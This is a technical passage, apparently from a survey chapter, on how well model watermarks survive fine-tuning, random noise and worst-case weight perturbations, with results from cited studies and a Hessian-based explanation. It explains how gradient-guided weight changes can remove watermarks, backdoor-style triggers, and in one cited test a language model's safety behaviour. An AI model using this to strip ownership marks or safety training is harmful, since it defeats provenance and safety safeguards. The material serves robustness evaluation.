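Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps. In its simplest form, each step is

θ ← θ − η · ∇L_new(θ),

where L_new is the loss on the new data, ∇L_new is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The total perturbation is the sum of all the steps. The new data therefore determine its direction. No term in the loss pushes against the watermark, but none protects it either, so the watermark weakens if learning the new task happens to change the weights it depends on.

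Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on six collections of images, from faces to landscapes, for 5,000 steps each, and ranked the layers by how far their weights moved. The rankings were similar across the collections. Weights that rescale signals inside the network often moved the most, along with some that link the image to the prompt. Weights that encode the current denoising step moved little. The rankings show which layers change most, but two datasets could move the same layer equally far in different directions.

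Qi and colleagues compared the three running examples by fine-tuning all the weights of each watermarked model on four collections. Before fine-tuning, the TPR at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶ was 0.879 for WatermarkDM, 0.998 for SleeperMark and 1.000 for Cert-LAS. The table gives the TPR after fine-tuning. Smoothing is the step in the full Cert-LAS test that adds noise to the weights.

| New images | WatermarkDM, 400 steps | WatermarkDM, 800 steps | WatermarkDM, 2,000 steps | SleeperMark, 2,000 steps | Cert-LAS without smoothing, 2,000 steps | Cert-LAS with smoothing, 2,000 steps |
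|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.716 | 0.432 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0.137 | 0 | 0 | 0.984 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Landscape | 0.667 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArtBench (art) | 0.105 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |

WatermarkDM lost its watermark in every case, but faster on faces than on landscapes. Its TPR reached 0 by 800 steps on faces, but was still 0.155 after 1,600 steps on landscapes. The other two schemes lost very little. This fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that a trigger learned from a single image is easy to overwrite, but does not confirm it, because the schemes differ in many other ways.

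Small differences between SleeperMark and Cert-LAS deserve less weight because Qi and colleagues ran the competing schemes themselves and report single values without error bars. If SleeperMark's errors were spread evenly over the images, its fall from 0.998 to 0.984 on faces would correspond to a drop in bit accuracy from about 95 to 93 per cent.

Fine-tuning could also cause false alarms in the Cert-LAS sign test, because it may change how even an unmarked model draws cats. Qi and colleagues ran their label-based test on fine-tuned unmarked models, using three versions of Stable Diffusion and three of the four collections. The classifier gave the target label to between 10.1 and 12.7 per cent of the images, well below the 42.6 per cent needed for a claim. They do not report the same check for the sign test, which produced the TPRs in the table.

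They also tested three ways of adapting a model that take less compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added numbers that combine into a change to the full weights, and its rank limits how complex that change can be. After 2,000 steps on images in the style of the cartoon *Naruto*, WatermarkDM scored 0 at every rank tested, from 20 to 640, while SleeperMark scored 0.996 at rank 20 and 0.988 at rank 640. DreamBooth teaches a model one particular subject, here a dog. After 1,000 steps, WatermarkDM had a TPR of 0.209, compared with 0.988 for SleeperMark and at least 0.999 for Cert-LAS. Custom Diffusion, which also teaches a model new subjects, reduced WatermarkDM to 0 within 500 steps, while SleeperMark and Cert-LAS stayed above 0.99.

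The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because the learning rate, data and method also affect how far the weights move. Gan and colleagues measured this distance for classifiers, but Qi and colleagues do not report it for their fine-tuned models. Qi and colleagues show sample pictures as evidence that the models learned the new subjects and styles, but they give no fidelity scores.

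### When noise tolerance does not carry over

The apple watermark shows why an evaluator should not rely on a noise test alone. It survived random noise until the noise ruined the generator, but it did not last long under fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of a watermarked CIFAR-10 model on its original training images, without the watermark. Verification failed once they had used 20 per cent as much data as for embedding. More training on the original images gives little reason to expect worse pictures, so the model probably remained useful after the watermark had gone.

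They also tried a score that averages only the SSIM values above 0.8, and with it verification succeeded up to 50 per cent. This works because some attempts still produced a nearly perfect apple while others failed. The score is reasonable because an unmarked model should almost never produce that picture by chance, but it ignores every failure, so it can remain high when very few attempts succeed. Counting the successes and comparing the count with results from unmarked models would be easier to justify.

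NeuralMark performed better under a narrower kind of fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues replaced the final layer of each classifier, then trained only that layer and the layers containing the watermark on a new set of images. All 256 bits of the watermark survived in each of eight tests. Three older schemes that also embed watermarks in the weights kept between 70 and 100 per cent of their bits.

Whether 70 per cent counts as a failure depends on the threshold. Yao and colleagues require 88.29 per cent, or 227 of the 256 bits, which makes the probability of a chance match less than 2⁻¹²⁸. At a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶, 167 matches would be enough under the coin-toss assumption, and all the older schemes would have passed, since the worst result among them was 180.

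The learning rate also affects whether a watermark survives when a second one is trained into the same layers. Yao and colleagues tested this on a NeuralMark model while moving it to a new task. At a learning rate of 0.001 the original watermark kept all its bits, and at 0.01 it kept 92 per cent. At 0.1 it kept 51 per cent, about chance level, but the classifier's accuracy also dropped from 94 to 75 per cent.

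### Whether a lost watermark is really gone

Ngo, Heng and colleagues (*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, 2025) compared five watermarks that rely on trigger images, including those of Bansal and colleagues and Gan and colleagues. They trained classifiers on part of CIFAR-10 and embedded each watermark with 200 trigger images. The triggers were images with added noise, images with added text, unrelated pictures of house numbers, and images with small changes designed to mislead a classifier. They then fine-tuned the models on another part of CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the data) at three learning rates.

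The share of trigger images that received the agreed label fell for all five schemes, and none was consistently the best. Giving all the trigger images the same label usually worked better than using several labels, perhaps because the network has less to memorize.

Ngo and colleagues then trained the weakened models again on the original training data, without any trigger images. In many cases the watermark came back, sometimes completely. Recovery was clearest for the unrelated pictures and after fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. It was weakest for images with added text, where retraining sometimes weakened the watermark further. In their explanation, mild fine-tuning leaves the weights close to the original solution, which fitted both the training data and the triggers, so training on the original data can pull them back towards it. If the weights have moved too far, they settle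 on a different solution.

A model that fails the test after fine-tuning may still carry traces of its watermark. In a dispute, a neutral party could retrain the suspect model to look for these traces, or the owner could do so if the hosting service lets customers fine-tune it. However, some retrained models swung between high and low trigger accuracy, so a verifier who picked the best of 30 epochs would have 30 chances of a false alarm. The verifier should decide in advance when to measure, and should retrain several unmarked models the same way to see how often they pass.

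## Worst-case changes compared with random ones

Noise, rounding and ordinary fine-tuning change the weights without regard to the watermark, so testing with them measures how reliable verification is when nobody is trying to make it fail. In a worst-case test, the evaluator limits how far the weights may move and then searches within that limit for the change that most weakens verification.

The owner can best run this test, as an audit before releasing the model, because the key lets them calculate how each change affects the watermark. An outsider has to guess at part of that effect. The audit gives the owner an idea of how small a change to the weights might make the watermark unverifiable.

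### Searching for the most damaging change

Gan and colleagues define the worst case for a classifier through the loss on the owner's watermark samples, L(θ, D_w), which is low when the model gives the agreed answers. With a perturbation budget ε, the worst-case perturbation is the δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(θ + δ, D_w) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε · ‖θ‖₂.

The same definition works for other watermarks if the owner substitutes a suitable loss. For a hidden message, the loss could measure how far the decoded bits are from the correct ones.

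The loss is only a stand-in for the verification score. Suppose one change to the weights makes the model misclassify 10 out of 100 trigger images, with a loss of 10 each, and leaves the rest almost perfect. The average loss is about 1.0, but 90 images still get the agreed label. Another change might lower the probability of the agreed label to 0.45 for all 100 images, with a rival label at 0.55. The average loss is only 0.8, but every image fails. An evaluator who looked only at the loss would keep the first change, even though the second does more damage to verification, so the evaluator has to run the full verification test after the search.

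Gan and colleagues point out that nobody can solve the maximisation accurately for a deep network, because the loss depends on the weights in too complicated a way. They approximate the solution with a single step:

δ = ε · ‖θ‖₂ · ∇L(θ, D_w) / ‖∇L(θ, D_w)‖₂

The evaluator runs the watermark samples through the model and computes the gradient of the loss. Dividing the gradient by its length gives a vector of length 1, and multiplying by ε · ‖θ‖₂ scales that vector to the maximum allowed length. If the weight vector had a length of 50 and ε were 0.03, the perturbation would have a length of 1.5, regardless of the gradient's length.

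One gradient step takes little compute, but the gradient describes the loss only very close to the original weights. Further away, the steepest direction may be different. When a watermark is well embedded, the model already gives nearly every trigger image the agreed label with high confidence. Those images contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so its direction depends mostly on the few images with lower confidence.

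A longer search recomputes the gradient along the way. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models that combine images and text, describes the basic step, which changes the weights to increase the loss and then projects them back into the allowed region if they have left it. Repeating this step lets the search follow a curved path instead of a straight line.

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a worst-case perturbation within a bound, but replaces the projection with a fixed step size to save computation. This shortcut is reasonable in training, where the method uses it. In an audit it would be a problem, because the size of the change would depend on the length of the gradient, and two models with different gradient lengths would be tested with changes of different sizes. With a fixed step of 1, for example,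 a gradient of length 0.2 changes the weights by 0.2, while a gradient of length 0.02 changes them by only 0.02.

### Why a search gives only an upper bound

Let r* be the shortest distance at which some change makes verification fail. If a search finds a failing model at distance r, then r* is at most r. If the search finds no failing model within r, r* may still be smaller than r, because a better search might find one. More searching can therefore only lower the estimate of r*. Showing that r* is at least some value requires a mathematical proof, such as the one behind a certified radius.

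An evaluator's report that a watermark fails within a budget therefore deserves more trust than a report that it survives. The failing model is itself evidence of the failure, while a survival result depends on how hard the evaluator searched.

The evaluator can catch some weak searches by comparing detection rates across budgets. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case detection rate cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured rate rises by more than sampling error can explain, the search at the larger budget missed a more damaging change.

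### Distances of 0.14 and 0.03 in a classifier

Gan and colleagues were the first to show clearly how close a model that fails verification can be to the original. They moved the weights of a watermarked classifier along two directions, one towards a copy they had fine-tuned on clean data for 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, and the other along the gradient of the watermark loss at the original weights. They tested relative distances of up to 0.2 either way along each direction, as well as combinations of the two, and measured the watermark success rate and the accuracy on clean images.

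Fine-tuning reduced the watermark success rate to a low value at a relative distance of 0.14. The success rate was close to zero within a distance of 0.03 along the adversarial direction. Accuracy on clean images remained high in both cases, so these models would still be worth stealing.

The adversarial change was about 4.7 times shorter than the fine-tuning change (0.03 versus 0.14). This ratio compares the adversarial direction with fine-tuning rather than with random noise. The true ratio could be larger or smaller, because both distances are upper bounds. The fine-tuned copy ended up at 0.14, but the watermark may have failed earlier on the way there. The 0.03 comes from a straight line along one gradient, so a longer search might find a failing model even closer.

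Many image classifiers contain BatchNorm layers, which rescale the values inside the network using stored averages that no longer fit once the weights change. Gan and colleagues therefore recalculated these averages on clean data to restore accuracy before taking either measurement. Their result shows that a useful model without a working watermark exists nearby, but the shift along the gradient alone may have left a less accurate model. The relative distance also appears to cover only the weights, not the recalculated averages.

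### Random and adversarial directions in Stable Diffusion

Qi and colleagues carried out a similar test on Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 2026, this time with a truly random direction. They gave the model the weights

θ′ = θ_w + ε_N · d_N + ε_A · d_A,

where θ_w stands for the watermarked weights, d_N for a vector of random signs and d_A for the adversarial direction, which they describe as the one that degrades verification most. The numbers ε_N and ε_A set how far the weights move in each direction. Varying both produces a grid of models, including models with random and adversarial changes at once. For each point on the grid they measured the TPR at an FPR of 10⁻⁶.

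SleeperMark's detection rate dropped noticeably under random weight changes with a magnitude of 0.009. In the adversarial direction, a magnitude of 0.0003 was enough to degrade it significantly. Both kinds of change also weakened WatermarkDM's verification, but Qi and colleagues give magnitudes only for SleeperMark.

The ratio of 0.009 to 0.0003 is 30, but later in the paper Qi and colleagues refer to a "tenfold asymmetry" in this experiment. They may have meant it loosely, as an order of magnitude, or read the grid at a different level of detection. The two magnitudes also do not describe equal damage. If "significant degradation" is worse than a "noticeable drop", the ratio at equal damage would be above 30.

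Qi and colleagues don't state the length of d_A, which causes more uncertainty. The ratio of 30 holds only if 0.0003, like 0.009, is a change per weight. They may instead have scaled d_A to the length of the weight vector, as Gan and colleagues did in their plots. In that case 0.0003 would be a relative distance. With a weight norm of 1,000 (again a made-up figure), the adversarial change would have an L2 norm of 0.3, and the random change would be about 880 times longer.

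The experiment therefore supports the claim that the adversarial direction needs a much smaller change, but doesn't show how much smaller. Anyone who cites a ratio from it should also give the two magnitudes and say that the scale is missing.

### Detection within fixed L2 budgets

In a second test, Qi and colleagues limited the L2 norm of the change to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and searched within each budget by projected gradient descent, the repeated step-and-project method described above. For WatermarkDM, the goal was to make the triggered pictures look like those of a clean model. For SleeperMark, it was to push the decoder's output towards all zeros, which would match a random message in about half its bits. For Cert-LAS, it was to train the generator so that the private classifier would recognise cats as cats again.

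The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 10⁻⁶. The second column gives the change per weight if the budget were spread evenly over about 860 million weights.

| L2 budget | Change per weight | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.879 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.000007 | 0.781 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.000014 | 0 | 0.861 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.000020 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 |
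| 0.8 | 0.000027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These changes are very small. For comparison, converting weights of about 0.01 (an assumed figure) from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers rounds each one by about 0.000002, which gives an L2 norm of about 0.06 over the whole network. The smallest budget in the table is only about three times as large. Rounding errors of this size are unlikely to harm a watermark, because they are unrelated to it.

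SleeperMark lasted longest of the three. Its TPR barely changed at a budget of 0.2 (the rise from 0.998 to 0.999 could be measurement error), but it fell from 0.861 at a budget of 0.4 to 0.060 at 0.6. Under the independent-error formula from earlier, those two rates correspond to bit accuracies of about 89 and 75 per cent, so the message was still partly readable at 0.6. At an FPR of 1 per cent, a verifier would have detected most of the same images. These estimates are rough, because a search that pushes every bit towards zero damages only the bits that should be one.

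Random changes also look less harmful in the budgeted test than they did in the grid. A random change with an L2 norm of about 264 noticeably lowered SleeperMark's detection rate, while an optimised change with a norm of 0.6, about 440 times smaller, almost eliminated detection. This comparison assumes that both experiments changed the same layers, which Qi and colleagues do not state explicitly.

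Cert-LAS without smoothing gave the most surprising result. It had survived fine-tuning almost intact, but under a worst-case search it failed first, with a TPR of zero at the smallest budget. WatermarkDM, which had lost its watermark to fine-tuning, still had a TPR of 0.781 at that budget. (Cert-LAS with smoothing did far better.)

An owner who had tested only fine-tuning would have ranked the schemes wrongly for worst-case changes. Qi and colleagues do not explain why the ranking reverses, but it is possibly because Cert-LAS relies on small, consistent shifts in the classifier's scores. Training on cartoons or landscapes has no particular tendency to reverse these shifts. A search that directly targets the classifier's decision can reverse them all together, and the sign test then finds no evidence of a watermark, even if the reversal is very small.

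A better search could change parts of this ranking. It could not reverse the failure of unsmoothed Cert-LAS within a budget of 0.2, but it might find a way to defeat SleeperMark at that budget. The search against WatermarkDM had to calculate back through the entire image-generation process, which may have made effective weight changes harder to find. Qi and colleagues do not report how many steps each search took, so WatermarkDM and SleeperMark may look more robust than they are.

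They do not report the quality of the modified models' pictures either. Changes this small seem unlikely to ruin a generator, but their size alone doesn't show that quality was preserved, because the search chose their direction to alter the generator's output.

### Tests published since May 2026

The Stable Diffusion grid, which tested random and adversarial directions, was published in May 2026, and no comparable test seems to have appeared by October. Other work on model ownership from those months relies on random noise for part of its evidence.

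*Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) presents a watermark for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. One of its robustness tests adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the weights, as a "simple proxy" for unstructured change or mild corruption. Whether 0.05 is mild depends on the size of the weights. For weights around 0.02, the noise would be 2.5 times as large.

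Another test in the same work simulates model merging, which averages the weights of two models. Loading a second fine-tuned model would be expensive, so the test replaces it with the watermarked model plus random noise. If α is the share of the watermarked model in the average and z is the noise vector, the result is

α · θ_w + (1 − α) · (θ_w + σ · z) = θ_w + (1 − α) · σ · z.

The test on a simulated second model is the noise test at a smaller magnitude, as *Echoes within the Reasoning* acknowledges, so passing both is weaker evidence than passing two different tests. A real second model would differ from the first in a direction determined by its training data.

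*Membership is Ownership* (2026) tries to prove ownership of a diffusion model without a trained-in signal. It uses membership inference, which judges whether particular images were in a model's training data. Its main comparison changes the weights with a LoRA update, two kinds of fine-tuning, and Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.01. The noise simulates quantization or deliberate noise injection.

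At an FPR of 10⁻⁴, the detection rate was 0.629 for the unmodified model, 0.614 with the weaker noise and 0.684 with the stronger noise. There is no obvious reason for more noise to make a model easier to identify, so differences of this size most likely come from chance. Repeated draws would show whether they do. These rates are for typical noise, and someone who searched for a damaging direction might get a very different result.

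### What a report should state

The three experiments on adversarial directions differ in what a reader can learn from the published description:

| | Classifier, two directions | Stable Diffusion grid | Stable Diffusion, L2 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of size | Relative distance | Per weight for random signs, unclear for the adversarial direction | L2 norm |
| Search | One gradient | Not stated | Projected gradient descent, number of steps not stated |
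| Random directions | None (fine-tuning instead) | One vector of signs | None |
| Fidelity | Accuracy, after recalculating BatchNorm averages | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sizes tested | Up to 0.2 either way | A grid of magnitudes | Four budgets |

Evaluators should state the norm and scaling whenever they report the size of a weight change. Giving the L2 norm, the relative distance and the typical change per weight takes one line and would have removed the uncertainty about the adversarial magnitude of 0.0003. Evaluators should also name the layers the search could change, because a budget of 0.4 means something different for one layer than for a whole network. They should also disclose anything else they adjust, such as BatchNorm averages.

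How thoroughly the evaluator searched for a damaging change matters most when the watermark survives. The evaluator should state the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and should check whether doubling the steps lowers the detection rate further, which would mean the search stopped too early. Fine-tuning tests have a similar weakness. Gan and colleagues observe that many watermarks were judged resistant to fine-tuning in tests with small learning rates. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who used 0.001 or even 0.0001, as an example.

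For random directions, the report should give the number of draws and the spread of the results. For an adversarial direction, if the key allows new trigger prompts or images, the evaluator should also score the model on some that the search did not use, because the change may defeat the watermark only on the samples used in the search.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) is a good example of how to report fidelity. It presents a watermark for mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text through only some of their components, called experts. One experiment switches off experts that might carry the watermark. It plots the remaining detection rate, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, against the loss in benchmark accuracy and the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The results are averages over three random seeds, with error bars, and lines on the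 plots mark how much an ordinary fine-tune would degrade the model. The plots therefore show whether the watermark disappeared before the model became useless.

When a modification such as quantization also affects innocent text, *WoE Wrote It?* applies it to that text and counts the false alarms at the original thresholds.

Finally, a report should show detection over the whole range of budgets, from no change to complete failure. SleeperMark would look unaffected if tested only at a budget of 0.2, and useless if tested only at 0.8. Cert-LAS without smoothing had zero detection at all four budgets tested, so it starts to fail somewhere below 0.2, and only tests at smaller budgets could show where.

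## Why a worst-case direction needs so little distance

The watermark's loss rises steeply in only a few directions in weight space. A search can find one of them, but a random change almost never points along one, so it has to move the weights farther to raise the loss by the same amount. A short calculation shows how large this difference in distance should be and why measured differences vary.

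Let L(θ) be a verification loss, which rises as verification gets worse. For a small perturbation δ, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each of the d weights, and g·δ is the sum of each slope times the change in that weight. H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change as the weights move. Verification fails once the loss has risen by a margin m, which is smaller when the verification threshold is stricter.

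### A step along the gradient and a random step

Very close to the original weights, the loss is approximately linear. In this approximation, a step of length r along the gradient g raises the loss by r‖g‖₂, the largest increase possible for a step of that length.

The change in loss from a random step is also a sum of d terms, but about half of them are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, every slope is 0.01 and every weight moves by 0.001. If all the weights move in the harmful direction, the loss rises by 0.1. If each weight moves up or down at random, the numbers of positive and negative terms typically differ by about √10,000 = 100, so the loss changes by only about 0.001 and is as likely to fall as to rise. In general, a random step of length r changes the loss by about r‖g‖₂/√d.

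*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact distribution of the ratio between the first-order change from a random step and the largest first-order change possible for a step of the same length. This ratio concentrates near zero as the number of weights grows. With a million weights, it is typically 0.001. A ratio of 0.005 or more occurs about once in 1.7 million draws, and 0.01 or more about once in 7 × 10²² draws. Repeating a noise test will therefore not find the worst case by luck.

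### Moving every weight by the same amount

Some noise tests move each weight by the same amount s, up or down, as Qi and colleagues did with their random signs. The most damaging step of this kind moves every weight in the direction that raises the loss. The total rise is s times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the L1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁. Random signs typically change the loss by s‖g‖₂, so the ratio between the two effects is

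‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂.

This ratio equals √d if all the slopes have the same size, and 1 if only one slope is nonzero. For normally distributed slopes, it is about 0.8 · √d.

In real networks, the slopes are unevenly distributed, and the more uneven they are, the further the ratio falls below √d. Sun and colleagues found that normalization layers, such as BatchNorm, were the most sensitive components in both networks they tested. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, they used the gradient to choose 100 weights and the sign of each change. Changing each of these weights by 1 cut accuracy on ImageNet from 72.5 to 0.1 per cent, while changing 100 random weights by the same amount had almost no effect.

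### What curvature adds

For Stable Diffusion's UNet, √d is about 29,300, so if only slopes mattered, random noise would need to be tens of thousands of times longer than the worst-case change. The measured ratio is only 30, and curvature is one possible explanation for the difference.

The Hessian has d perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, called an eigenvalue. A random step of length r spreads its squared length over all of them, with r²/d in each on average. A direction with curvature λ then adds ½λr²/d to the loss, and the average total is

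r² · tr(H) / (2d),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the eigenvalues. A slope raises the loss on one side and lowers it on the other, but upward curvature raises it on both sides. These small contributions therefore add up instead of cancelling. They also grow with the square of the distance, so doubling the noise quadruples the rise.

Setting each rise equal to the margin gives the distances at which verification fails:

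- along the gradient: m / ‖g‖₂
- in a random direction: √(2dm / tr(H))

Suppose a network has 1,000,000 weights, a gradient of length 10, a margin of 1 and a trace of 20,000. The worst-case distance is 1/10 = 0.1. The random distance is √(2 × 1,000,000 × 1 / 20,000) = √100 = 10, which is 100 times as long.

The first-order term alone would suggest a ratio of 1,000, because a random step of length r changes the loss by only about 0.01r through the slopes and would need a length of 100 to use up the margin. Curvature uses up the margin at a length of 10. At that length, the slopes typically add or subtract only about 0.1, which moves the breaking distance to about 9.5 or 10.5. Different random draws should therefore give similar results. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that different random directions produced nearly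 identical curves in language models.

### Why a measured ratio can be far below √d

Dividing the two distances gives

ratio ≈ ‖g‖₂ · √(2 / (m · h)), where h = tr(H)/d is the average curvature.

The number of weights affects the ratio only through the average curvature, so a network twice as large would have the same ratio if its average curvature, gradient length and margin were the same. The ratio also depends on the margin, so a more lenient threshold can lower it for the same model. With m = 4 instead of 1, the distances in the example become 0.4 and 20, and the ratio falls to 50.

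With the example's gradient and margin, an average curvature of 0.22 instead of 0.02 would produce a ratio of 30. The SleeperMark result is therefore compatible with this account but doesn't confirm it, because Qi and colleagues' description of the experiment gives no values for the gradient, curvature or margin. Without those values, all three could be chosen to match any ratio.

An owner could test the explanation by estimating the trace of H. For a random sign vector z, the owner averages the losses at θ + s·z and θ − s·z, then subtracts the original loss. The slope terms cancel, leaving approximately ½s²zᵀHz, which averages to ½s²·tr(H) over many draws of z. The owner can then use the trace, the gradient and the margin to predict the ratio and compare it with the measured one. If the two are very different, something else is responsible, such as a weak adversarial search or noise so large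 that the expansion no longer applies.

Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that ratios far below √d are common. They moved every weight by the same amount, either with random signs or with the signs of the gradient of the ordinary loss:

| Network and test | No change | Random signs, 0.01 | Gradient signs, 0.001 | Gradient signs, 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 72.5 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 62.2 |
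| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 94.3 | 75.1 | 36.1 | 93.3 |
| Transformer, translation score (BLEU) | 35.33 | 34.82 | 33.62 | 35.21 |
| Small network, sentence-parsing accuracy (%) | 87.3 | 79.8 | 80.6 | about 87.3 |

In the first three rows, gradient signs at 0.001 did more damage than random signs at 0.01, while gradient signs at 0.0001 did less. Random-sign changes must therefore be between 10 and 100 times larger than gradient-sign changes to do equal damage. For the parsing network, the ratio is slightly below 10. ResNet-34 has about 22 million weights by the usual count, so its √d is about 4,700.

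These figures are for ordinary accuracy. Each chosen change used only one gradient, so a longer search might raise the ratios. Uneven slopes could also account for part of the shortfall, because a sign step moves each weight by the same amount regardless of how steep its slope is.

### Average and worst-case sharpness

The trace gives the average curvature, but a search can look for the largest. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, distinguish three measures of how sharply the loss rises around a model. Average-direction sharpness is the mean rise over random steps of length r, worst-direction sharpness is the largest rise within that distance, and ascent-direction sharpness is the rise after a single step of length r along the gradient. Where the gradient is zero, ascent-direction sharpness is undefined. For small r, the average and worst-case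 measures are then approximately

- average: r² · tr(H) / (2d)
- worst case: r² · λ₁ / 2

The average measure depends on the mean eigenvalue, and the worst-case measure depends on the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. A model can therefore be nearly flat on average but very sharp in the worst-case direction.

In image classifiers, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian can be far larger than the typical ones. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) describes a continuous bulk of eigenvalues and a few much larger outliers, about as many as the classifier has categories. Researchers first saw this pattern in small networks and later in networks with tens of millions of weights. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reviews several other studies with similar findings. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear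 outliers for a classifier with ten categories, ranging from 828.6 down to 20.5. The median eigenvalue in the bulk was 0.0134, about 62,000 times smaller than the largest outlier.

Such outliers barely affect the curvature along a random step. In a network with a million weights, a random step would have on average one millionth of its squared length along the steepest direction. An eigenvalue of 828.6 in that direction would then add only about 0.0008 to the curvature along the step. If the bulk eigenvalues averaged 0.0134 (an assumption, since that figure is a median), they would contribute about 16 times as much. Noise tests therefore mostly measure the bulk, even though a search for the worst-case direction can exploit the outliers.

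All these spectra are for the ordinary training loss. A watermark's loss has its own Hessian, whose spectrum may have a different shape. An owner could measure that spectrum with the same numerical methods.

Large eigenvalues can also shorten the worst-case distance in the example above, because the formula m/‖g‖₂ ignores curvature along the gradient. If the gradient pointed along a direction with a curvature of 200, which is 1 per cent of the trace, the loss would rise by 10r + 100r². The rise would reach 1 at a distance of about 0.062 instead of 0.1, and the ratio would increase from 100 to about 160.

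### Why a chosen direction can spare the ordinary task

Besides requiring a smaller change to the weights, a chosen direction can harm the watermark without harming the ordinary task. Random noise tends to harm both.

The ordinary task has its own loss, with its own gradient and Hessian. Training has already brought this gradient close to zero, so the harm from a small step depends mainly on curvature. Suppose the task's Hessian also has a trace of 20,000. In the example, the random step of length 10 that breaks the watermark also raises the task loss by about 1. The chosen step has a length of only 0.1. If the task loss has average curvature in that direction, it rises by

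½ × 0.1² × 0.02 = 0.0001.

The harm to the task is 10,000 times smaller because the step is 100 times shorter and the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance.

The chosen direction might also be steep for the task. With a task curvature of 800 along it, the same short step would raise the task loss by 4, and the model would probably be useless. If only a few directions are that steep, the chosen one is unlikely to be among them unless the watermark and the task rely on the same features. Gan and colleagues' classifier stayed accurate after they recalculated the BatchNorm averages, so a chosen direction can leave the task largely unharmed.

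Evidence from language models supports both parts of this explanation. Chen and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion weights on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. When they added noise in random directions, the scores hardly changed until the noise passed a certain level, then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99 per cent confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves the safety score unchanged in more than 90 per cent of random directions.

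However, the abilities did not all fail at the same noise level. Coding was more fragile than general ability in two of the models, and safety was more fragile in the third. A watermark could likewise fail at a somewhat lower level of random noise than the ordinary task. Under the quadratic approximation, this happens when the ratio of trace to margin is larger for the watermark than for the task.

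Along the worst-case directions, every ability failed at the smallest step that Chen and colleagues plotted, but they found selective harm in another test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for ten steps, then moved the original weights along the resulting direction. Safety collapsed quickly, while general, mathematical and coding ability remained intact. A single direction can therefore remove one trained-in behaviour and leave others in place. A watermark is also a trained-in behaviour, though Chen and colleagues did not test one.

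### The same gap for noise in images

Researchers first worked out much of this geometry for changes to a classifier's input. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares random noise in an image with the smallest change that alters the image's label. Here, d is the number of pixel values and r* is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the label changes.

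If the boundary is flat, the shortest route runs straight towards it, over a distance r*. In a space with d dimensions, a step in a random direction gets only about 1/√d as close to the boundary as a direct step of the same length, so random noise must have a length of about √d · r* to reach it. In an intermediate case, where the search for the worst change is confined to a random subspace with k dimensions, the distance is about √(d/k) · r*. A search limited to a random 1 per cent of the dimensions therefore needs only about ten times the worst-case distance.

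Fawzi and colleagues checked the second formula on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. The ratio of measured to predicted distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10, for subspaces with as little as 1 per cent of the dimensions. These averages do not cover single random directions, for which the theoretical bounds are much wider. For one ImageNet classifier, √d is about 400, and they show an example in which random noise had to be clearly visible to change the label, while the worst-case change altered it without being clearly visible.

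Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. For linear classifiers, they found the same √d scaling, provided that the classifier's weight vector is random. This condition resembles the one for sign steps, where the ratio approaches √d only if the slopes are fairly even.

The result also requires the boundary to be almost flat. A boundary with curvature κ bends by about ½κd·r*² over the sideways distance √d · r* that random noise covers. This bend is small compared with r* only if κ · r* is far below 2/d. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so the condition is already strict for a single random direction. Stable Diffusion's UNet has about 5,700 times as many weights, which makes the condition proportionally stricter. A ratio close to √d is therefore less plausible for weights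 than for pixels.

Input noise and weight noise also differ because training pushes the watermark loss's gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, but doesn't normally do this to the slopes with respect to the pixels. First-order reasoning therefore explains input noise better than it explains weight noise.

### Where the expansion fails

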